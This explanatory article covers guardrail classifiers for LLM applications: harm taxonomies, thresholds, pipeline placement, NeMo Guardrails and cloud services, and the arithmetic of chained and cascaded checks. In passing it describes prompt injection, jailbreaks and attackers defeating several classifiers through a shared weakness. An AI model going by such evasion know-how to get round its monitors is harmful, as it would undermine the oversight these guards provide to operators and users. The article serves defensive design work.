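# Guardrail classifiers for LLM applications: multi-stage pipelines and single-model moderation

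## What is a guardrail classifier?

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels text entering or leaving an application built on a large language model (LLM), so that ordinary software can allow the text, block it, redact part of it or escalate it for review. Developers also call these classifiers guard models or moderation models, an older term borrowed from social media. An application may run several classifiers as separate checks or use one that makes all its judgments in a single pass.

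Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, gives a card number for the refund and pastes in an email from the courier. The shop can check this message before it reaches the LLM. The card number is personal data, which the software might mask. The pasted email could contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to give an LLM instructions its user did not intend. The customer's own words could be a jailbreak attempt, meant to get the model to ignore its rules, or a plain request for something harmful. The message could also be off topic, such as a request for help with homework.

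The LLM then drafts a reply, which the shop can check too. The draft might contain abuse, another customer's address, or a promise of a refund that the shop's terms do not allow. To catch a false promise, a classifier needs something to compare it with, such as the shop's refund policy. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt for it to use in its answer. The classifier can then compare the draft with the fetched policy. If the assistant can also issue the refund, it is an agent, an LLM application that takes a series of actions by calling tools, and its tool calls need checking as well.

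Vendors offer roughly this range of checks. AWS's *Create your guardrail*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service, lists filters for harmful content, prompt attacks, denied topics, chosen words, sensitive information and answers that stray from their sources. The service also offers a logic check that could, for example, limit a customer-service chatbot to products in stock. IBM covers harm, jailbreaks, unsupported answers and faulty tool calls with one family of models, Granite Guardian, which checks text against whichever criterion the developer names. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* suggests uses for a small guard model that include keeping a customer-service bot out of casual conversation.

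Checking the request and checking the reply are different tasks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines prompt moderation as judging whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation as judging whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The prompt is needed because a reply such as "yes, about two hours" can be harmless or alarming depending on the question. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to leave the reply out when its guard judges a user's message, and to include both when it judges the reply. A classifier that judges a reply together with its prompt is an exchange classifier.

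### Why add a separate model?

The LLM behind the shop's assistant has probably been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the usual reason for adding a classifier anyway, defense in depth. The company trains its models to respond safely, then adds further layers of protection on inputs and outputs to handle what the training misses.

An LLM's developer trains it to refuse what the developer considers harmful, but the shop may care about other things. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game, a topic that a general-purpose model has little reason to refuse. A separate classifier lets the forum enforce its own rule without retraining the LLM, which it may be unable to do. Software can also act on a label more easily than on a refusal written in prose. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which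 describes a guard for prompts only, lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as actions a label can trigger before the LLM generates any text.

Guardrails take extra compute. OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. Guards also make mistakes, and *Safety Reconstructed* cites findings that they become overconfident on jailbreaks and lose accuracy on text that differs from their training data. These failures are a reason to keep the LLM's own refusals as a backup.

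### From moderation filters to guard models

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. The classifier detected sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Much of the work went into the training data. Harmful text is rare in real traffic, so the team used active learning, in which the current model helps select the most useful examples for people to label.

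A year later, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta argued in *Llama Guard* (2023) that moderation tools of this kind suited chat assistants badly. None of the tools separated the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the assistant. They used small models and enforced fixed policies, and developers could reach them only through an API and couldn't fine-tune them. The team instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow written moderation instructions, which include a list of forbidden categories that a developer can replace. To train the model to apply whatever list it receives, they sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the example's label to "safe".

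Most later guards follow that pattern but are broader in scope. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a new version of its moderation model, built on GPT-4o, that takes images as well as text. That version was still current when OpenAI published *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) in June 2026. Meta's latest guard, Llama Guard 4, is a 12-billion-parameter model for text and images. It was released in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced guards in three sizes that cover 119 languages and dialects.

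OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, goes further with written policies. The developer supplies a policy at the time of use, and the model reasons about it before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), released in June, can do something similar, with a short reasoning trace. Still, few guardrail models explain their judgments. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 and found only three that do. Older guards also remain in use. In October, *UniGuard* (2026) still listed Llama Guard 3 as an example of a widely used guard.

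Nearly all of these guards are decoders, the kind of model used in chatbots. A decoder reads text from left to right and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A decoder guard usually writes its verdict as text, one token at a time, which makes it a generative guard. An encoder reads the whole text at once, so its representation of each word draws on the words before and after it, and a small final layer turns the result into scores. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing out a verdict is an inefficient way to classify. Its encoder has 0.3 billion parameters, while the decoders it is compared with have 7 to 27 billion.

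The two distinctions do not always coincide, since a decoder can also have a scoring layer. One version of Qwen3Guard has such a layer and scores a reply token by token while the LLM is still generating it. The choice of design matters most for delay, especially tail latency, which is the delay of the slowest requests. One measure of tail latency is the 99th percentile (P99), the delay that one request in a hundred exceeds.

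### What counts as harmful

A classifier needs a list of harms and a rule for what counts as each one. The best-known list comes from MLCommons, an industry nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the list's 12 hazard categories into three groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
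| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

Under most categories, a response may describe a harmful activity, such as violent crime, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Developers can switch off the contextual categories where they do not apply. For example, sexual content is a hazard in an app for children but may be the purpose of another product.

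Ghosh and colleagues wrote these definitions to grade the replies of general-purpose chatbots. The shop also needs to catch off-topic chat and prompt injection, which the definitions don't cover, and inaccurate answers, which they mostly don't cover. Annotators pass medical or legal advice that carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right. A guard trained on this taxonomy alone would let the false refund promise through.

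Vendors adapt the list or write their own. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories because Meta gives elections their own category and, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model, adds code interpreter abuse for applications that call tools. OpenAI's 13 categories include neither privacy nor defamation. Qwen3Guard has nine, including personal data, politically sensitive falsehoods and, for inputs only, jailbreaks. Two guards can therefore classify the same message differently while each applies its own policy correctly, and a guard's score on another organization's benchmark partly measures how closely its policy matches the benchmark's.

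### From score to decision

Guardrail classifiers differ in what they output. Llama Guard 4 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a second line of category codes such as "S1,S2". Granite Guardian outputs yes or no. OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A higher score means more confidence that the category applies.

A threshold is the score above which the output counts as a flag. If the shop sets its threshold for violence at 0.5, a message that scores 0.62 gets flagged, but it would go through if the threshold were 0.8. Some systems flag low scores instead. In AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a high score means that the reply is well supported, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks replies that score below 0.7, and raising it blocks more.

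When a guard scores many categories, software needs a rule for combining the scores. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a common interface to many guards, uses the highest category score as the overall score, according to its page *OpenAI Moderation*. Generative guards write their verdicts as text, so the score isn't directly visible. Inan and colleagues recovered one from the probability that the model assigned to its first token. Mozilla.ai's interface to Llama Guard 3, described on its page *Llama Guard*, returns the verdict and category codes without a score, so developers have no threshold to adjust.

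OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocks. A polite refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful request. OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to recalibrate their thresholds.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the shop's assistant receives a million requests, 0.1% of which are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95%, meaning it catches 95% of the harmful requests, and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

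| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%. If the shop blocks every flagged message, more than nine in ten of the customers it turns away did nothing wrong. The cause is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Writing *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

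precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the share of harmful requests *p* is tiny, there are so many harmless requests that even a small false positive rate *f* produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, *f* would have to fall below 0.1%.

Published comparisons mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the shop, F1 is 0.16. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier's precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.97. Test sets often have a similar balance. In the data that Inan and colleagues labeled for Llama Guard, 48% of the prompts were harmful. A high F1 on such a set is a poor guide to how many customers a guard would wrongly stop, so the false positive rate is worth checking separately. Mozilla.ai measured it for Llama Guard 3 at 2.8% on XSTest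 and 12.6% on OR-Bench. Both benchmarks use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the rate on a shop's ordinary traffic should be lower.

F1 also depends on which content counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and developers can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the largest model, switching from strict to loose raises F1 (out of 100) from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis safety benchmark. The Qwen Team's reported average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, whereas a developer has to choose a mode for live traffic without knowing the correct labels.

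A guard also performs better on some categories than others. OpenAI's 2026 information sheet reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarizes performance across thresholds and would be 1 for a perfect classifier. Sexual content scores 0.950 and threatening harassment scores 0.637. A team that applies one threshold to every category should expect a very different mix of misses and false alarms in each.

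## How are production guardrail systems put together?

A check can sit at five places in an LLM application. For example, when a customer asks the online shop's assistant for a refund for a lost parcel, the customer's message is the user input. Software then fetches the shop's refund policy, which is retrieved text. The LLM makes a tool call to get the parcel's status from the courier's system, and the record that comes back is the tool result. The assistant's reply to the customer is the output.

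### Where a check can sit

An input check runs before the LLM does, so blocking a request here wastes the least computation. But it can't catch problems in the LLM's reply, such as a false answer to a harmless question. A check on retrieved text can drop a document containing hidden instructions before the LLM reads it. Tool results need a similar check because they also come from outside the system. A courier's record, for example, might include text typed by a stranger. If the LLM can issue a refund, the system has to check the tool call before it runs, since the money may be gone by the time the LLM writes its reply. An output check examines the reply before the customer reads it and can catch problems regardless of their cause.

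Products differ in where they run checks. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has four "intervention points": user input, tool call, tool response and output. Microsoft scans retrieved documents for hidden instructions at the user input and tool response points. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes agents that often take dozens of steps for one request, each with a different risk, and introduces a way to choose the checks for each step.

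Output checks are harder when the assistant streams its reply, showing text to the user as the LLM generates it, because the check has to judge an unfinished answer. NVIDIA's guardrail library, NeMo Guardrails, collects the reply in chunks of 200 tokens by default. Each check reads the new chunk plus the last 50 tokens of the previous one, in case a sentence straddles the two. By default, the library sends each chunk to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error, but the user already has the text. A false refund promise fits into 200 tokens, so the shop's customer could read all of it. Developers can reverse the order, but the customer then waits for the check at every chunk.

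According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails scans streamed responses synchronously by default, holding text back until the scan finishes. An optional asynchronous mode sends text immediately and scans it in the background, but it can't mask personal data.

### Five ways to combine checks

Suppose the shop has three jailbreak detectors, A, B and C, and each flags a message it scores above 0.5. A customer's message scores 0.2 on A, 0.8 on B and 0.35 on C. Whether the message gets through depends on how the shop connects the detectors.

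When checks run in series, any check can block the message. Later checks then don't run, so they can't reverse the decision. This arrangement is called a blocking chain. A check can also change the text before passing it to the next one, for example by masking a card number. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives a small configuration with two input checks. One uses Presidio, a tool for finding personal data, to detect names, email addresses and phone numbers. The other uses regular expressions (character patterns) to detect security-related keywords and Social Security numbers.

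The checks in a series can be very different. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, an LLM labels user-submitted text "safe", "review" or "block", and fixed rules then look for contact details and banned words. One test message praises a product and gives an email address. The LLM labels it "safe", the rule changes the label to "block", and the software keeps the LLM's reasoning in the record. Because the rules can only make a decision stricter, they can catch a message that someone has tricked the LLM into approving, but they can't unblock a customer's harmless message.

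**Checks in parallel.** All three detectors start at once, and B's flag blocks the message. Any detector can still block, so the outcome is the same as in series, but the wait is usually shorter. An example in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* runs a content-safety model alongside a model that keeps the conversation on topic. NVIDIA advises against running input checks in parallel if they alter the text, since the result can depend on which check finishes first. When one block cancels the remaining checks, the log may list only one reason for a message that broke several rules.

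**An escalation cascade.** A takes little compute, so it checks every message. The shop sets A to pass anything that scores below 0.1 and block anything above 0.9. The rest goes to C, which is slower and more accurate. This message scores 0.2 from A, so it goes to C, which passes it. C can clear a message that A scored as uncertain, which no check in a blocking chain can do. However, a message that A scores at 0.05 never reaches C, so the cascade can't catch a harmful message that A wrongly scores that low. Anthropic has built a cascade to protect its own models. The second stage can also be a person. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns scores and leaves it to the application to block the message, retry or send it for human review.

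**An ensemble that averages scores.** The mean of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.35 is 0.45, so the message passes despite B's high score. No detector can block a message alone, because even a score of 1 from B would give a mean of only 0.33 if A and C both scored 0. Averaging therefore suppresses a false alarm from one detector, but also a correct alarm that only one detector raises. The scores must also measure the same thing. The AWS service returns a severity score for harmful content and a confidence score for personal data, according to AWS's *Concepts*, so averaging the two would mix how severe the content is with how sure the detector is that personal data is present.

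The shop replaces its detectors with one classifier that scores every label in a single pass, returning, say, 0.7 for jailbreak, 0.01 for violence and 0.95 for personal data. Software applies a threshold to each label and can respond to each differently, perhaps by masking a card number but blocking a jailbreak. The shop gets the full set of labels for every message, including blocked ones. However, it loses a separate check that might catch the model's mistakes, and retraining the model to improve one label can change its behavior on the others. The model also has to run again on the reply, which doesn't exist when the customer's message arrives.

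Production systems mix these arrangements. An application might run its input checks in parallel, wait for the LLM's reply and then run its output checks in series.

### One request through NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails runs between an application and its LLM. Developers list their checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, in a configuration file. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 built-in rails, many of which connect to other organizations' models and services, including Meta's Llama Guard and security products from Cisco and CrowdStrike.

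NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five main types of guardrail: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output rails. It lists input and output rails as the most common. Execution rails check the inputs and outputs of tools. Unlike a classifier, dialog rails steer the conversation by working out what the user wants and choosing what the assistant does next.

Suppose the customer writes, "My parcel never came. Can I have a refund?" and adds a card number. The shop uses all five types of rail and takes its input and output rails from NVIDIA's example configuration. The message goes through these steps.

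| Step | What happens | Does an LLM generate text? |
|---|---|---|
| Input rails | An LLM answers yes or no to whether the message should be blocked | Yes |
| | A detector looks for jailbreaks, and another rail masks the card number | No |
| Dialog: intent | The library finds the five most similar example messages, and an LLM uses them to name the intent, such as "ask for refund" | Yes |
| Dialog: next step | A prewritten flow decides what to do next | Only if no flow matches |
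| Execution rails | If the next step is an action, such as looking up the order, rails check what goes in and comes out | Depends on the rail |
| Retrieval rails | The library fetches passages from the refund policy, and rails mask personal data in them | No |
| Reply | The assistant sends a prewritten message or a new one | Only if there is no prewritten message |
| Output rails | An LLM judges whether the reply is harmful, and a further call compares it with the policy | Yes, twice |

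One question can thus lead to six LLM calls, only one of which writes the reply. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes an option that merges the three dialog calls into one, which reduces the total to four but may lower quality. The yes-or-no checks depend heavily on how well the chosen LLM follows their instructions. If it doesn't follow them reliably, NVIDIA recommends using a purpose-built guard model instead.

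The order of the steps is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists retrieval rails immediately after input rails, but in the worked example in NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the library fetches documents only after it has identified the user's intent and determined that it should answer. The order within a stage also matters. NVIDIA's example configuration puts the masking rail last among the input rails, so the LLM that screens the message receives the customer's full card number. If that LLM is an outside service, the shop has already sent the number to another company before masking it. Listing the masking rail first would prevent this.

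If the LLM check on the input answers "yes", the library returns "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and stops before the dialog steps run or the LLM drafts a reply. If an output rail blocks, the customer sees the same sentence, but the shop has paid for all the earlier calls. Developers can also have the library return an exception, which in an example from NVIDIA includes the name of the check that blocked the message. The library may also block a message that the model hasn't judged. A reasoning model can use up its token allowance, 1,024 by default, before it reaches a yes or no, and the library treats the empty answer as unsafe.

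The full sequence runs on an engine called LLMRails. NVIDIA also offers IORails, a faster engine that runs only input, output and tool checks. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails can start generating the reply while the input checks run, then discard the draft if a check blocks the input. IORails turns this feature off when an input rail rewrites text, because the LLM would otherwise read the unmasked version. It also runs rewriting rails before the others, which solves the card-number problem. When a check fails to run, the customer gets a message about an internal error instead of the usual refusal. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* notes that this lets the application distinguish an outage, which is worth retrying, from a policy decision.

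IORails can check that a tool call names a permitted tool and that its arguments are in the right format. Developers can add checks for a particular tool, such as having an LLM judge the call. NVIDIA warns that tool messages skip the input rails in LLMRails, so the shop would have to check the courier's record separately.

The shop needs retrieval rails, which run only on the LLMRails engine, and per-tool checks, which run only on IORails. A configuration that includes both produces an error. The shop could use LLMRails and guard its refund tool with execution rails, or it could split its checks between two configurations.

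### Managed cloud services

With a library such as NeMo Guardrails, the developer chooses the models and the order in which they run. Cloud providers sell guardrail checks as a service and make more of those choices themselves.

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks a prompt against all the configured policies in parallel. If any policy blocks it, the user gets a message the developer wrote in advance. Otherwise the LLM replies, and the service checks the reply, which it can block or return with personal data masked. When the service blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the LLM. When it blocks a reply, the customer pays for both checks and the blocked reply. Like OpenAI, AWS keeps updating the underlying models, and it recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails.

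For applications that use retrieval, AWS lets developers mark which part of a prompt to check, so they can exclude search results from the check. The shop could use this to stop its own documents from triggering flags, but hidden instructions in a retrieved page would then go unchecked.

In Microsoft Foundry, a guardrail is a set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to check for it and what to do if it appears. The classifiers come from another Microsoft service, Azure AI Content Safety. For a model, a control can either block the text or only annotate it, meaning it reports the problem and lets the text through. Guardrails for agents are still in preview, and their controls can only report and block together, so a team can't test one on live agent traffic without blocking messages.

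An agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks input and output for violence at the "High" setting, while the agent's checks them at "Low" and has no violence control on tools. The agent therefore uses "Low" for input and output, and nothing scans its tool calls or their results for violence. Despite its name, "Low" catches the most content, because it flags everything of low severity and above. Microsoft's table nevertheless calls it the least restrictive.

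Google's Model Armor screens prompts and replies, including text inside documents such as PDFs. Its inspect-only mode logs violations without stopping anything, and a second mode also blocks them. Even in the blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict. The service that called it is responsible for stopping the message, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, so a faulty integration could let flagged text through. Google advises starting with inspect-only to learn how often the filters would block real traffic. Model Armor checks each prompt and reply separately and keeps no conversation history, so it can't judge a reply together with its prompt, as an exchange classifier does.

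| | Where checks run | What a check can do | What stops the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Input, retrieved text, tools, output | Allow, alter or block | The library |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Input and output | Block or mask | The service |
| Bedrock's detect-only API | Wherever the application calls it | Return scores | The application |
| Foundry | Input and output; for agents, also tool calls and results | Annotate or block; for agents, block | The service |
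| Model Armor | Prompts and replies | Log, redact or return a verdict | The calling service |

### Why systems end up with many parts

A company seldom designs its whole guardrail system at once, and several groups may set the rules. The cloud provider sets some of them. Foundry customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the main content filters, and nobody can turn off Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material. Administrators above the application team often have their own requirements. Microsoft lets them mandate minimum guardrails for every model deployment in a subscription, and Google's "floor settings" do much the same for a project. The shop's developers then add whatever their assistant needs, such as a rule against discussing competitors.

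A platform team can add checks without involving an application's developers. In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) places NeMo Guardrails in front of a banking assistant as a proxy (a program that relays requests), without changing the agent's code. However, with this setup two teams may check the same message without knowing about each other's rules.

Guardrail systems usually use separate tools for personal data because, to mask a card number, software must locate its exact start and end, whereas a harm filter can give one label to the whole message. Many kinds of personal data also follow a fixed format that a simple pattern can match. Companies had often bought software for finding such data before they had an LLM application, and vendors let them reuse it. For example, Model Armor can take inspection templates from Google's existing Sensitive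 Data Protection service. Microsoft has a separate product, Purview, that audits prompts and responses and classifies the sensitive information in them.

Legal requirements also affect which components a system has. A company may need records of possible violations for its auditors, including those it didn't block, and Google suggests the inspect-only mode for this purpose. Model Armor doesn't store the content it screens unless the customer turns on logging, which is a separate component with its own settings. Some companies must also keep their data within a region such as the EU. Not every filter is available in every region, so a company that operates in several may end up with different checks in each.

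Teams add checks when they add features. In Foundry's guided setup, Microsoft asks whether an agent will generate, modify or execute code, and a "yes" switches on additional controls. Teams probably add checks after incidents too. If the shop's assistant promised a customer a refund that the terms didn't allow, the team could add an output rule for messages about refunds in an afternoon, while retraining a classifier and retesting all its other labels might take weeks. Removing the rule later would be harder to justify, because someone would first have to show that the other checks catch the same mistake.

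## How do errors combine when checks are chained?

Adding a check changes the error rates of the whole system. Suppose again that the online shop receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and that each of its checks has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. One check alone misses 50 harmful requests and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. A second check can reduce the misses or the false alarms, depending on how the team connects it to the first.

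### When any check can block

In a blocking chain, a harmless request gets through only if every check passes it. A check with false positive rate *f* passes a harmless request with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks make their mistakes independently, these probabilities multiply, and the chain's false positive rate is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ).

If five checks each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of harmless requests. For the shop, that means about 49,000 wrongly blocked requests, compared with 9,990 for a single check. To keep the total at 1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

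A harmful request gets through only if every check misses it, so the chain's recall is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

Weak checks can therefore add up to a strong chain. Five checks that each catch only 60% of harmful requests would together catch 99%. Chaining adds much less when the checks are already good. The shop's first check catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so the other four can catch at most 50 more. They would also block about 39,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 780 for each extra harmful request stopped.

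The same arithmetic applies wherever any one of several judgments can trigger a block, including override rules inside a single-pass classifier such as GLiGuard. It applies again at every step an agent takes.

Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a chain of checks to block jailbreaks and prompt injection, and measured some of the checks separately, in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. A simple classifier based on word statistics blocked 96.5% of attacks and 13.0% of harmless prompts. A pair of pretrained toxicity and jailbreak classifiers blocked 50.6% of attacks and 5.5% of harmless prompts, and Google's guard model ShieldGemma blocked 4.6% and 2.3%. If their errors were independent, a chain in which any of the three could block a prompt would block 98.4% of attacks and 19.6% of harmless prompts. The two weaker checks would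 add less than two percentage points to recall and more than six to the false alarm rate.

### When a second check has to confirm the flag

In a cascade that escalates flagged requests, the system blocks a request only if both stages flag it. With independent errors, both rates are products:

*R* = *r*₁*r*₂ and *F* = *f*₁*f*₂.

Two of the shop's checks chained together would catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of harmful requests. The shop would miss 98 attacks instead of 50, but it would block only 100 harmless requests instead of 9,990, raising precision from 9% to 90%. The share of requests escalated to the second check is *pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁, where *p* is again the share of requests that are harmful. That is only 1.1% of traffic here, so the second check can be slow and expensive.

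An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade can't catch more than the first stage does. The usual remedy is to lower the first stage's threshold. If this raises its recall to 99.5% and its false positive rate to 10%, the cascade would catch 94.5% of attacks, almost as many as a single check, with a tenth of the false alarms. It would also escalate about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

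The best-known cascade of this kind is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). It searched images by testing many small windows, almost none of which contained a face. The first stage could use two simple image features, with a threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set while letting through 40% of the other windows. The complete detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features, but on a difficult dataset with 75 million windows, it evaluated an average of 10 features per window.

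Because the rates multiply, ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of other windows will together keep about 90% of the faces and six in a million of the other windows. Each stage can be a poor classifier by itself as long as it rarely rejects a face.

Viola and Jones also noted that later stages have a harder task, because the windows that reach them have already passed the earlier stages. A stage's false positive rate is higher on those windows than on all windows. If each stage's rate is measured only on the cases that the previous stage sends it, the product of the rates is exact, even when errors are not independent. Multiplying two rates from vendors' datasheets, each measured on all kinds of traffic, gives the right answer only if the errors are independent.

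### When checks make the same mistakes

Checks are unlikely to make independent errors, even when different teams build them from different data. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on agents' actions, cites Eckhardt and Lee as showing that when several teams write versions of the same software separately, differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make the versions fail together.

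Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and every check catches them, while 10% are hard and each check catches half of them. Each check then has a recall of 95%. If two checks miss hard attacks independently of each other, both will miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 2.5% of all attacks. If their errors were independent across all attacks, both would miss only 0.25%.

For two checks, a correction term accounts for the overlap. If *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts on harmful requests, the chance that both catch an attack is

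*r*₁*r*₂ + *ρ*√(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)*r*₂(1 − *r*₂)),

and the chance that both miss it rises by the same amount. Harmless requests have their own correlation and follow the same formula, with *f* in place of *r*. In the example above, *ρ* is about 0.47. The table shows what a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of request would do to the shop's results.

| Arrangement of the shop's checks | Correlation | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
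|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Blocking chain of two | 0 | 99.8% | 2.0% | 3 | 19,880 |
| Blocking chain of two | 0.5 | 97.4% | 1.5% | 26 | 14,935 |
| Second check confirms flags | 0 | 90.3% | 0.01% | 98 | 100 |
| Second check confirms flags | 0.5 | 92.6% | 0.5% | 74 | 5,045 |

When any check in a chain can block a request, overlap between the checks halves the gain in recall, but it also reduces false alarms because the checks tend to flag the same harmless requests. If five checks each flag 1% of harmless requests, the chain blocks 1% of them when the checks all flag the same ones and 5% when no two checks flag the same one. Independent checks would block 4.9%, which is close to the worst case.

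Overlapping errors do more damage when the second check must confirm the first before a request is blocked. The second check confirms many of the first one's false alarms, so the shop blocks 5,045 harmless requests instead of 100, and precision falls from 90% to 16%. Multiplying two small false positive rates can therefore underestimate the combined rate by a factor of 50.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in medical testing, where calling a patient positive if either test is positive corresponds to a blocking chain. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, worked through data on a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers, and the pair also caught 9, because the second test missed the same patient. If the errors had been independent, the pair should have caught 99%.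 Among 1,299 patients without cancer, the pair's false positive rate was 13.6%, compared with the 18.9% expected under independence. Ten cancers are too few for a reliable recall figure, but both results differ from independence in the direction the formula predicts.

People who combine medical tests still often assume that the results are independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they do so because the assumption simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' results depend on one another. Guardrail buyers lack the same information, since a vendor usually publishes results only for its own model.

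The little evidence on language models suggests that their errors overlap substantially. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites a finding that when two models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they give the same answer more than half the time. Attackers can also look for a weakness that several checks share. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) draws on earlier security research to argue that exploiting such a weakness to defeat one classifier can defeat the whole set. It also notes that research on LLM safeguards has combined them without measuring whether their errors differ. A team can measure this by running two checks on the same labeled requests and counting how often both are wrong, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

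### When only unsure cases go further

A cascade that escalates unsure cases follows a different formula. Suppose the first stage confidently blocks a share *a* of harmful requests, confidently passes a share *m*, and escalates the remaining share *u*. If the second stage catches a share *r* of the attacks that it receives, the cascade's recall is

*R* = *a* + *ur*.

If the first stage confidently passes a share *m* of attacks, the pipeline misses them, and even a perfect second stage can't raise recall above 1 − *m*. The false positive rate likewise can't fall below *b*, the share of harmless requests that the first stage confidently blocks.

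Suppose the shop's first stage confidently blocks 90% of attacks, escalates 6% and confidently passes 4%. If the second stage catches 90% of what it receives, recall is 95.4%. A perfect second stage would raise recall only to 96%, because the 4% that the first stage confidently passes would never reach it. Overlapping errors matter in this example only for the escalated cases, where they reduce the share that the second stage catches. It matters more whether the first stage has low confidence when it is wrong.

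Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for escalation in general classification tasks. A cascade should escalate a case when

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of running the second model, expressed in units of accuracy. The usual rule considers only the first model's confidence. That works well if the second model is about equally accurate on every case, since the first model's weakness is then the only thing that varies.

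Jitkrittum's team identified three situations in which the usual rule can fail. The second model may be a specialist that handles some of the cases it receives worse than the first model would. The labels may be so noisy that neither model can do better on the hard cases, which makes escalating them a waste. Live traffic may also differ from the training data, so that the first model's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy. In all three situations, the team got better results by training a small additional model to decide when to escalate.

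### GuardChain's three stages

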